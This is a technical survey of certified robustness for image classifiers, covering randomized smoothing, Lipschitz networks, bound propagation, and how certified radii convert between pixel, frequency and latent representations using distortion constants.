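# Certified robustness for perturbations defined in frequency, parameter and learned spaces

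## What a robustness certificate says and what an l_p ball leaves out

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon" for a photograph. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and output the highest-scoring one. They do well on ordinary test images, but small, deliberately chosen changes to an image, called adversarial perturbations, can mislead them. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the best-known case, in which adding noise too faint for a human to notice makes a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

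Engineers can train a network on examples of adversarial attacks, but that protects only against attacks resembling the ones they tried. A robustness certificate is a proof, for one input, that the classifier assigns the same label to every point in a stated set around that input. No attack that stays inside the set can change the label, even if it uses a method nobody has invented yet.

The stated set is usually an l_p ball. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Write x for that list and δ for a change added to it. The p-norm of the change is

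‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p).

For p = 2, the norm ‖δ‖_p is the ordinary straight-line length of δ, and for p = ∞ it is the largest absolute value among δ's entries. The l_p ball of radius r around x contains every x + δ with ‖δ‖_p at most r. The certified radius is the largest r for which a method can prove that the predicted label stays constant throughout the ball. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the method certifies at r.

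The word "correctly" matters in that last definition. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out, a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is right. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a classifier that outputs the same label with the same confidence for every input. All its predictions can be certified, but the classifier is useless. The paper adds that an image can be certified even after an attacker has altered it, so a certificate is no evidence that an input is clean.

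Deciding exactly whether a label is constant over a ball is NP-complete for common networks, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Practical methods are therefore conservative. They certify a ball only if the label is constant there, but they can fail to certify other balls where it is also constant. Most certificates come from randomized smoothing, a bound on how fast the network's scores can change, or propagating the whole set through the network layer by layer.

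### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, called the smoothed classifier. To label an image, g runs f on many copies of it, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to g, and f may remain as fragile as before.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the vote can be trusted. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that f returns the winning label under noise, and suppose p_A exceeds one half. Then g returns that label for every x + δ whose l_2 length is below

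R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p.

Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof assumes only that f returns the winning label on at least a share p_A of the original cloud. Among all functions with that property, the one that loses most from the move is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. After the move, it returns the winning label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R. Every other such f does at least as well. Just beyond R the linear classifier's vote flips, so without further knowledge of f, Gaussian noise certifies an l_2 ball and nothing outside it.

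For a neural network p_A has no formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound p_A that fails with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If p_A is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

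This procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not constant, so a smoothing certificate holds with high confidence but not certainty.

For example, if σ = 0.5 and p_A is at least 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the certified l_2 radius is about 1.16. An l_2 perturbation of length 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or a thousand values by 8 steps each on the 0 to 255 scale.

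The method's main attraction is that the theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be arbitrarily large. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a common recipe, which puts a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of an ordinary classifier so that the classifier sees denoised copies. The method requires extra computation, and choosing σ involves a trade-off because more noise increases the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0.

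### The margin of a Lipschitz network

A second route looks at the scores themselves. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. Let F(x) be the vector of scores and let the margin M(x) be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) gives the resulting certificate in l_2: the label cannot change for any δ shorter than

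M(x) / (√2·L).

The factor √2 appears because the worst-case change in the score vector lowers the top score and raises the second-highest by equal amounts, so the gap between them shrinks √2 times as fast as the vector moves. Computing the margin takes one run of the network. The guarantee is deterministic, meaning that it holds with certainty, apart from rounding errors, provided L really is an upper bound.

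A large margin means little without a small, known Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 colour pictures. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within an l_2 distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that multiplying the constants of the individual layers always gives a valid L. For a network trained in the usual way, however, the product tends to be enormous and the certified radius close to zero. Designers therefore build the layers from orthogonal matrices. An orthogonal matrix is an isometry, meaning that it preserves the distance between every pair of points, and a chain of isometries has L = 1 however long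 it is.

The best results of this kind are recent. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 92.7% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). A model with two billion parameters reaches 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1. Cohen and colleagues reached 37% at that radius with smoothing seven years earlier, though on a sample of 500 images and with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee.

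The two methods are more closely related than they look, because the smoothing radius also follows from a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues note that applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a label gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, whatever f is. This function is at least Φ⁻¹(p_A) at x, and the label keeps its majority while the function is positive. Since the function falls at a rate of at most 1/σ, it stays positive within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, which is the smoothing radius.

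### Bound propagation

The third method starts from the stated set. If the current label's score minus a rival label's score has a minimum above zero over the set, the current label outscores that rival everywhere in the set. Proving this for every rival gives a certificate. Bound propagation computes a guaranteed lower bound on this minimum.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which has a forward and a backward pass. The forward pass finds an interval for each neuron that contains every value the neuron can take on the set. Within that interval, it replaces the neuron's nonlinear step, usually max(0, z), with a straight-line bound. The backward pass combines these bounds into a linear function of the input that lies below the score difference everywhere in the set. The minimum of a linear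 function a·x + b over an l_2 ball of radius r is easy to compute exactly, as it equals the function's value at the centre minus r‖a‖₂. Every approximation errs on the safe side, so the certificate holds with certainty, but it may be far too cautious.

Interval-based verifiers are especially conservative for l_2 balls, because one interval per neuron describes a box, and the box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For n = 3,072 that factor is about 55. Chiu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network at radius 24/255, about 0.09. A standard interval-based verifier certified none of the test images. Their method, which tracks how the ball tilts and stretches as it passes through a layer, certified 52.5%, and 58% when it also split hard cases into subcases. Attacks had already ruled out certifying more than 59.5%.

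Bound propagation can be loose on balls, but unlike the other two methods, it does not require a ball. It can start from any set over which the first layer's outputs can be bounded.

### An everyday change against the certified radius

Now brighten a 32 × 32 colour image slightly, by adding 0.05 to each of its 3,072 values and ignoring any that would pass 1. That is about 13 steps out of 255, the sort of difference a passing cloud makes. Its l_2 length is

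0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.77.

The smoothing certificate from the worked case has a radius of 1.16, which covers a uniform brightening of up to about 0.021 per value, or roughly five steps out of 255. The largest radius that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, 108/255, covers about two steps.

Increasing the noise does not solve the problem. Reaching 2.77 with p_A = 0.99 would require a σ of about 1.19, and the typical disturbance to a pixel value would then exceed the whole range from black to white. With σ = 0.5, p_A would have to be so close to 1 that 100,000 samples could not establish it even if they all agreed.

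Changing the norm helps with brightness but not with much else. An l_∞ ball of radius 0.05 contains the brightened image. But shifting an image with a sharp black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 1. That change has an l_∞ norm of 1, and an l_∞ ball of radius 1 around any image contains all possible images. Cullen and colleagues also single out rotation and translation as changes that l_p certificates are unlikely to cover.

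If better methods certify larger l_p balls, those balls can include changes that should alter the label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows two changes to an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball". One is nearly imperceptible and has an l_2 length of 24.3. The other removes the tennis ball, leaving a strawberry, and has an l_2 length of 23.2. A certificate large enough to cover the first change would also cover the second, proving that the classifier still predicts "tennis ball" after the tennis ball is gone. The example is a little awkward because the original photograph contains both objects, but *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that the same problem must occur in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small l_2 change.

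The shape of an l_p ball is a poor match for uniform brightening because the ball allows the same perturbation budget in each of 3,072 independent directions, and brightening uses only one of them.

### Stating the set in another representation

The alternative is to describe the change in terms that suit it. A brightness change adds the same number b to every value of x, and its size can be limited by requiring |b| ≤ 0.05. In pixel space, the allowed images form a line segment that extends 2.77 to either side of x, well beyond the ball of radius 1.16, but none of them has the tennis ball erased. A proof for this set involves one unknown number, compared with 3,072 for the pixel-space ball.

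Any set of this sort needs a map that connects the representation to the input, a distance in the representation, and a budget in that distance. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) defines an explicit function for each of hue, saturation, lightness, brightness and contrast, rotation, translation and occlusion, and applies the l_p norm to the function's parameters. The ordinary pixel ball is the special case in which the parameters are the pixel changes. *Is Certifying l_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends work on l_p balls partly because many of the existing methods carry over to such sets. The rotations of an image do not form an l_p ball, for example, but their parameters can lie in one. The same paper holds that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning in general. If that is right, every certificate of this kind depends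 on somebody's choice of a measurable substitute for that similarity.

The map can either produce inputs or take them as arguments. A map of the first kind turns a rotation angle into a rotated image, or a short code into a picture using a generative model, and the set contains everything the map produces from parameters within the budget. A map of the second kind turns an image into frequency coefficients or into the features that a trained encoder extracts, and the set contains every input whose representation is within the budget of the original's. The two descriptions agree when the map is invertible. When it is not, two very different images may have the same representation, so a set of the second kind built around one image also contains the other, at distance zero.

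Budgets in different representations also come in different units. A brightness budget of 0.05 and a pixel radius of 2.77 describe the same shift, because the map from brightness to pixels multiplies every distance by exactly √3,072. Other maps stretch some distances more than others, so a converted radius is only as tight as the bound on the stretching.

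## Testing whether a certificate carries over to another representation

The smoothing certificate worked out above has a pixel radius of R = 1.16. The corresponding radius for the image's frequency coefficients, or for its features inside an encoder, depends on how much the map between pixel space and that space can stretch or shrink distances.

Let T be a map from inputs to representations, and suppose that two numbers m and L satisfy

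m·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖T(x) − T(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. L is the Lipschitz constant from the previous section, an upper limit on stretching. The lower constant m limits shrinking: inputs a distance 1 apart have representations at least m apart. Together, m and L are the distortion constants of T. If m is above zero and L is finite, T is a bi-Lipschitz map.

For example, suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers and T = diag(2, 0.5), the matrix that doubles the first number and halves the second. T doubles the length of a step along the first axis, halves the length of a step along the second, and scales a step in any other direction by a factor between 0.5 and 2. So L = 2 and m = 0.5.

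Distortion constants depend on the input and output norms. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines a separate constant for each pair of input and output norms, and substituting one constant for another requires a conversion factor. All distances below are l_2 unless stated otherwise.

### From the representation to the input

Suppose a classifier h takes representations as input, and a certificate shows that its label is constant within distance r of T(x). If T has Lipschitz constant L, then the complete system h∘T, which applies T to an input and then h to the result, has a constant label within distance r/L of x.

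*Proof.* If ‖x′ − x‖ < r/L, then ‖T(x′) − T(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ < r. So T(x′) lies inside the certified ball around T(x), and h gives both the same label.

If an encoder has L = 4 and a certified radius of 1.16 on its features, its certified radius on inputs is therefore 0.29. For diag(2, 0.5), which has L = 2, the same feature radius gives an input radius of 0.58. The proof does not use m, so T need not be invertible. If T maps two different inputs to the same representation, h gives them the same label.

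In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) prove this rule for a network split into an encoder and a classifier, with the smoothing noise added to the features instead of the pixels. (The printed theorem places the Lipschitz condition on the classifier, but the proof applies it to the encoder.) They also argue that rescaling the encoder gains nothing, because multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies both r and L by 10 and leaves r/L unchanged. Readers therefore need L to convert a feature-space radius into a pixel-space one.

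With L = 1, a radius certified for the features also holds for the image. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, use this to make the end of a network more flexible. Their network is 1-Lipschitz up to the last layer of features. A small network with one hidden layer, which is not 1-Lipschitz, then turns the features into scores, and they certify only this small network.

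The rule is usually conservative. For diag(2, 0.5), the inputs whose representations lie within 1.16 of T(x) fill an ellipse with half-axes of 0.58 and 2.32. The rule certifies only the disc of radius 0.58 inside it, which has a quarter of the area. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, describe another source of conservatism. Inputs within ε of x have outputs within Lε of the original output, but the certificate must hold for every point in that output ball, including points that no such input can produce. They accept this in exchange for speed. Their networks label every pixel of a 1024 × 1024 street scene and certify the result in under a tenth of a second.

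A local constant can recover some of the loss. If L_x bounds the stretching only between x and inputs within distance ρ of it, the same proof works inside that region, and the input radius is the smaller of ρ and r/L_x. The limit ρ is needed because L_x does not bound how much the map stretches distances from x to inputs farther away.

### From the input to the representation

Suppose a classifier f works directly on inputs and has certified radius R at x. If m > 0, f gives the same label as x to every input x′ whose representation satisfies ‖T(x′) − T(x)‖ < m·R.

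*Proof.* By the definition of m, m·‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖T(x′) − T(x)‖ < m·R. Dividing by m gives ‖x′ − x‖ < R, so x′ lies inside the certified ball.

For diag(2, 0.5), an input radius of R = 1.16 covers every change of size up to 0.58 in the representation. In the opposite direction, a representation radius of 1.16 also gives an input radius of 0.58, but only because m and 1/L are both 0.5. With diag(3, 0.5), a representation radius of 1.16 would give an input radius of 0.39, while an input radius of 1.16 would still cover representation changes up to 0.58.

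Whether the certificate carries over depends on m. If T keeps the first number of a pair and drops the second, the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1000) have the same representation, so m = 0. The inputs whose representation moves by less than some budget, however small, then form an infinitely long strip, and a certificate for a disc of radius 1.16 covers almost none of it. Limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1 would make the strip finite, but it would still contain every permitted value of the second number.

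The lower constant can also be zero for a one-to-one map such as T(x) = x³, which shrinks distances near zero by arbitrarily large factors. The formula then gives a radius of zero, but a direct calculation may give a larger one. For example, around x = 0, an input radius of 1.16 covers all changes in x³ up to 1.56.

The lower bound m has to hold between x and every possible input, not just those near x, because the set contains any input whose representation is close to T(x), including inputs very far from x. For example, the map that sends a number t to the point at angle t on a circle of radius 1 preserves distance almost exactly for small steps, yet it sends t and t + 2π to the same point. A local upper constant is safe within its region because the inputs it applies to are all near x.

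### When the classifier ignores what the map discards

When T merges inputs, one way to keep a guarantee is to have f depend on the input only through T(x). Inputs with the same representation then have the same label, so the certificate extends from the ball around x to every input that shares a representation with some point in the ball. In the example where T drops the second number, the disc of radius 1.16 becomes an infinite strip reaching 1.16 to either side of x. The representation budget is the full 1.16, even though m = 0.

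*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) proves this extension for classifiers whose label never changes under a given group of transformations, such as all translations. The paper deals mainly with point clouds, which are lists of positions in space like those a laser scanner records. For a translation-invariant classifier with certified radius r, the enlarged set contains every change Δ whose length is less than r after the average shift of the points is subtracted. For example, moving each of 100 points by 1 unit in the same direction is a change of length √100 = 10, more than eight times a radius of 1.16, but the certificate covers it because subtracting the average shift leaves a change of length 0.

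With randomized smoothing, the smoothed classifier must ignore the discarded information. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that Gaussian smoothing preserves invariance to translations, rotations, reflections and reorderings of the points. It also preserves invariance to whatever a linear T discards, because the base classifier receives only T(x) plus transformed noise. Smoothing can break invariance to scale. Suppose the base classifier gives x and 2x the same label. Noise with a fixed σ is half as strong relative to 2x as it is relative to x, so the smoothed classifier can label the two inputs differently.

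### Isometries lose nothing

For an isometry, m = L = 1, so the conditions ‖T(x′) − T(x)‖ < 1.16 and ‖x′ − x‖ < 1.16 hold for the same inputs. A certified radius of 1.16 on the representation is therefore also a certified radius of 1.16 on the input, and vice versa. Orthogonal transforms, including suitably scaled frequency transforms, are the standard example.

A map that multiplies every distance by the same number c works just as well, since m = L = c and only the unit changes. The brightness map in the previous section is an example, with c = √3,072.

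For other maps, converting a radius to the other representation and back can shrink it by a factor of L/m. With diag(2, 0.5), an input radius of 1.16 becomes 0.58 in the representation, and converting that back gives 0.29. The original guarantee of 1.16 still holds, so it is better to compute each radius from the original certificate.

A matrix W is easy to test. Luo and colleagues prove that it is an isometry on all inputs if WᵀW is the identity matrix. If instead WWᵀ is the identity and W has fewer rows than columns, L is still 1 but W sends some nonzero differences to zero, so m = 0. People call both kinds of matrix "semi-orthogonal", so you can't tell from that term alone whether an input certificate carries over.

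The same problem arises with networks. Zeng and colleagues' encoder can shrink distances, although they build it from orthogonal convolutions and describe it as distance-preserving. Its skip connections, which let a signal bypass a block of layers, output a weighted average of the block's output and its input. Averaging two 1-Lipschitz maps keeps L at most 1, but the two signals can cancel if they point in opposite directions. The paper's certificate still holds because it runs from features to pixels and needs only L ≤ 1, but this argument would not support a claim from pixels to features.

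### The rule for a generator

A generator G maps a representation, the code z, to an input image G(z). Suppose G has Lipschitz constant L_G and f has certified radius R at G(z). Then f gives G(z′) the same label as G(z) for every code z′ within R/L_G of z.

*Proof.* If ‖z′ − z‖ < R/L_G, then ‖G(z′) − G(z)‖ ≤ L_G·‖z′ − z‖ < R.

With R = 1.16 and L_G = 10, the certificate covers latent perturbations of size up to 0.116. Two latent codes that produce the same image don't invalidate the certificate, because f receives the same input for both.

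*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a more general condition, in which an increasing function ω bounds the distance between two images by ω(t) when their codes are t apart. The covered latent distance is then ω⁻¹(R), and a Lipschitz generator is the case ω(t) = L_G·t. ω(0) may be positive, which allows for generators that jump. If the possible jump is larger than R, the image certificate covers no latent move.

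Their main theorem assumes that codes follow a standard Gaussian distribution and that no label accounts for more than half of the generated images. Under these assumptions, for any classifier, more than 80% of codes have a latent move of length at most 2 that changes the label. Most images therefore cannot have a latent radius much above 2, and 0.116 is about 6% of that limit.

R/L_G is only a lower bound on latent robustness, so the true value may be far greater. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) searched for the smallest label-changing perturbations in both spaces and found no positive association between a classifier's ordinary and latent robustness. Ranking classifiers by pixel radius is therefore a poor way to find the one most robust to latent changes.

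A certificate computed on codes covers only images that G can produce, but an attacker who edits pixels can create others. Fawzi and colleagues give a construction that covers these edits too, with half the radius. Suppose f assigns the same label to every generated image within distance s of G(z). The construction defines a new classifier that replaces any image with the nearest generated image and then applies f. If x′ is less than s/2 from G(z), the nearest generated image is also less than s/2 from x′, so it is less than s from G(z) and has the same label. The new classifier therefore has a pixel radius of at least s/2 at G(z), with no restriction on the direction of the perturbation. The proof requires the nearest generated image, so it no longer holds if a numerical search returns one that is farther away.

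### Proved constants and estimated ones

Each rule derives a certificate from a constant, so an error in the constant makes the certificate wrong. For example, if an encoder has L = 8 but someone uses L = 4, a feature radius of 1.16 gives a claimed input radius of 0.29, when the rule supports only 0.145.

Estimating L and m from sample inputs can err in the unsafe direction. L is an upper bound on the ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of inputs, and m is a lower bound, so the largest ratio in a sample may be below L and the smallest may be above m. Sampling therefore cannot prove that a constant is valid, although a single pair with a ratio of 6 is enough to disprove L = 4.

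*Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) computes guaranteed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of generators by passing sets of possible gradients through the layers. The bound averages 681 for a small generator of handwritten digits. For a larger one trained on CIFAR-10 it is about 2.1 million, which would turn R = 1.16 into a latent radius of roughly 0.0000006. The proof technique can account for much of a bound's size, since an older provable method gave bounds more than 46,000 times as large on one network. The choice of norms also increases the bound, because the constant compares the sum of all pixel changes with the largest change in any code entry. This makes it valid for l_2 distances but much larger than necessary.

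*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives a radius on the features of a pretrained image encoder and converts it to pixels using the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. It estimates that constant with CLEVER, which samples gradients around the image and extrapolates to the largest. Jordan and Dimakis class CLEVER as a heuristic, not a provable bound. The paper reports 78.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, against 60.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. However, the 78.2% is only an estimate of certified accuracy because it depends on an unproved constant for every image, whereas the earlier methods had guarantees for their radii.

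An estimated constant does less harm when the certificate does not depend on it. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) train generators so that latent distance and change in image content stay within a factor C of each other. They measured values of C from 2 to 5 on 10,000 inputs. Their verifier passes a line segment of latent codes through the generator and then the classifier, and its proof for the images generated from that segment holds for any C. The estimate matters for a separate claim, that the segment contains every version of the intended change, such as every stage of closing an eye.

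The cleanest solution is to fix the Lipschitz constant before training. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) does this by building a variational autoencoder's encoder and generator from layers with chosen Lipschitz constants. The orthogonal encoders above use the same idea.

### A decision procedure

The table gives the constant and the converted radius for each combination of certificate and set.

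| Certificate computed on | Inputs to cover | Constant to find | Converted radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representations, radius r | All inputs near x | Upper constant L of T | r/L |
| Inputs, radius R | All inputs whose representation stays near T(x) | Lower constant m of T | m·R |
| Inputs, radius R | Images generated from codes near z | Upper constant L_G of G | R/L_G |
| Codes, radius ρ | Generated images near G(z) | Lower constant m_G of G | m_G·ρ |

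1. **Name the set.** Write down its centre, distance and budget, and which inputs belong to it. "Every image within 0.3 of x" and "every generated image within 0.3 of x" are different sets, and a proof for the second leaves most of the first uncovered.

2. **Name the map's direction.** Decide whether it takes inputs as arguments, like an encoder, or produces them, like a generator. Note also on which side of the map the certificate was computed.

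3. **Find the constant.** Use the table, and check that the constant is for the norms in which the certificate and the budget are stated. If the table calls for a lower constant of T and T merges inputs, the conversion fails unless the classifier depends on the input only through T.

4. **Ask whether the constant is proved or estimated.** A proved constant comes from the design of the layers or from a bound that covers the whole region in use. For a local upper constant, find the size of that region. If the constant comes from samples, call the resulting radius an estimate.

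5. **Choose a method.** With a proved constant and little distortion, convert the radius. If the conversion loses too much, certify the set directly, for example by bound propagation through the generator and classifier together. If an encoder has no proved constant, add the noise to the pixels and smooth the encoder and classifier as a single function. Cohen and colleagues' theorem then gives a pixel radius without using L. When the output of interest is the features themselves and there is no label to vote on, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for any encoder: the 1/σ bound from the previous section also holds with a smoothed robustness score for the features in place of a label's probability.

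## Frequency bands and other orthogonal transforms

A frequency transform describes an image by how much of each wave pattern it contains. For one 32 × 32 colour channel, the discrete cosine transform (DCT), the transform behind JPEG compression, produces 1,024 coefficients. The lowest-frequency coefficient measures overall brightness, the next few measure gradual changes such as shading, and the highest measure fine texture. The Fourier transform is similar, but its coefficients are complex numbers that give the position of each wave's peaks as well as its strength. A wavelet transform uses short patterns of several sizes, so each coefficient also corresponds to a location in the image.

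With the right scaling, all three transforms are isometries, so an l_2 certificate keeps the same radius after the transform. They are useful for describing sets that are awkward to state in pixels, such as all small changes to the 49 lowest frequencies.

### Why the l_2 certificate stays the same

Write the transform as a matrix T with TᵀT equal to the identity. For any two images,

‖Tx′ − Tx‖² = (x′ − x)ᵀTᵀT(x′ − x) = ‖x′ − x‖².

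This is Parseval's identity. It also holds for the Fourier transform, with the conjugate transpose in place of Tᵀ. For example, the Haar wavelet, the simplest wavelet, replaces two neighbouring pixels a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, whose squares add up to a² + b². Some popular wavelets, including the one in the lossy mode of JPEG 2000, are only approximately orthonormal, so they require the constants m and L from the previous section.

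Smoothing also requires the transform to preserve the noise distribution. Let η be pixel noise whose entries are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Then Tη is Gaussian because T is linear, and its covariance matrix is T(σ²I)Tᵀ = σ²I. The noise is therefore independent across coefficients and has the same standard deviation σ.

Adding the noise to the coefficients gives the same l_2 radius as adding it to the pixels. The base classifier receives the same distribution of noisy images either way, so p_A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) are the same. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any classifier and any orthogonal transform. If moving Gaussian smoothing into the DCT domain appears to give a larger l_2 radius, the improvement must come from something else, such as different training.

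### The scale factor in the Fourier transform

For a 32 × 32 channel, the Fourier transform is an isometry only if the forward and inverse transforms are both divided by 32. Much software scales it differently. By default, the Python library NumPy leaves the forward transform unscaled and divides the inverse by 1,024. *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio, 2025), whose verification method appears below, uses the opposite convention and divides the forward transform by 1,024.

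| Forward transform | Lowest coefficient of an all-white channel | Coefficient distance equal to a pixel distance of 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1,024 | 37.1 |
| Sum divided by 32 | 32 | 1.16 |
| Sum divided by 1,024 | 1 | 0.036 |

The same image therefore has coefficients that differ by a factor of 1,024 between the first convention and the last. If someone computes a coefficient radius of 37.1 with the plain sum but converts it with the last convention's formula, they multiply by 32 instead of dividing and claim a pixel radius of 1,188. That mistake is easy to catch, since two channels with values between 0 and 1 are at most 32 apart. Treating the plain sum as an isometry is a smaller error but harder to spot. A coefficient radius of 1.16 then becomes a claimed pixel radius of 1.16, when the true figure is 0.036.

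Transforming an all-white channel and reading the lowest-frequency coefficient shows which convention a program uses. The storage format also needs checking. The Fourier coefficients of a real image come in complex-conjugate pairs, so routines for real images store only 544 of the 1,024. Most of the stored coefficients must therefore be counted twice in the norm, and counting them once can understate a pixel distance by a factor of up to √2.

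From here on, coefficients are orthonormal unless stated otherwise.

### Budgets for coefficients and bands

Suppose each of k real coefficients may change by at most b, and the others stay fixed. The largest such change has l_2 length b√k, so the whole set fits inside a certified ball of radius R if b is below R/√k. For R = 1.16:

- over all 3,072 coefficients of a colour image, b is 0.021;
- over 49 coefficients, b is 0.166;
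- for a single coefficient, b is the full 1.16.

These budgets require no extra computation, but they cover only images that the ball already covers. A larger budget for a chosen band requires a certificate made for that band.

One way is to add noise only there. In the first section, brightening an image by 0.05 had an l_2 length of 2.77, and covering it with p_A = 0.99 needed σ = 1.19, which is far too much noise to add to every pixel. In the frequency domain, this brightening changes only three coefficients, the lowest-frequency one in each colour channel, by 1.6 each. Adding noise with σ = 1.19 to those three coefficients alone shifts the brightness of each channel by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.19/32 = 0.037, which a classifier can easily tolerate. The smoothing theorem still applies within this three-dimensional space, and gives a radius of 2.77 at p_A = 0.99.

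The certificate covers only uniform shifts of the three channels, not changes at other frequencies. Widening the band to the 49 lowest frequencies of each channel, with the same σ, brings back noise with a standard deviation of about 0.26 on a typical pixel value. This noise is smooth and looks like shadows and blotches, so a network cannot average it away as easily as grainy noise.

Some evidence supports this attention to low frequencies. Sun, Mehra and colleagues, in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, point out that Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency, while the power in natural images falls off roughly with the square of the frequency. Relative to the image, training with Gaussian noise therefore disturbs high frequencies far more than low ones. The researchers added single waves of l_2 length 4 to CIFAR-10 images and recomputed the certificates.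 For low and middle frequencies, the average certified radius stayed below 0.3 under all three training methods tested, with misclassified images counted as zero. High-frequency waves did much less damage. On a standard set of corrupted images, the average radius fell by up to 54% for low-frequency corruptions, which include fog, frost and brightness changes.

These results show that a single l_2 radius does not capture the large differences between frequency bands. They don't contradict any certificate, because a wave with an l_2 norm of 4 takes the image far outside the certified ball.

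### The √n barrier for per-coefficient budgets

The budget of 0.021 over all coefficients is small because it is an l_∞ radius, and the corners of an n-dimensional cube are √n times as far from its centre as its faces. An l_2 radius of R therefore yields an l_∞ radius of R/√n, whether the n coordinates are pixels or DCT coefficients. Papers that write d for the dimension call this the √d barrier.

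Gaussian smoothing cannot avoid the loss without more information about the base classifier. If δ points at a corner of the l_∞ ball, the vote of the worst-case linear classifier from the first section flips once the corner is more than R away. Awasthi and colleagues cite three 2020 papers showing that smoothing methods in general cannot improve on the √n factor in the worst case.

The noise needed to certify a fixed l_∞ radius through an l_2 certificate grows with image size. An l_∞ radius of 8/255, a common target, requires an l_2 radius of 1.74 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 12.2 for a 224 × 224 one. With p_A = 0.99, the corresponding values of σ are 0.75 and 5.2, and the second is more than five times the range from black to white.

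### How low rank eases the barrier

The worst case assumes that the classifier may respond to any direction. Awasthi and colleagues restrict it. Their classifier has the form g(u) = f(Πu), where u is the vector of DCT coefficients and Π is an orthogonal projection, a matrix that keeps the part of u lying in a chosen subspace and discards the rest. The loss then depends on how far an l_∞ change can move the part that survives:

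‖Π‖_{∞→2} = max ‖Πz‖₂ over all z with ‖z‖_∞ ≤ 1.

If g has an l_2 radius of R, its l_∞ radius is at least R/‖Π‖_{∞→2}.

*Proof.* Let z be a change with ‖z‖_∞ below R/‖Π‖_{∞→2}. Since projecting twice is the same as projecting once, g(u + z) = g(u + Πz). Πz has l_2 length below R, so the label stays the same.

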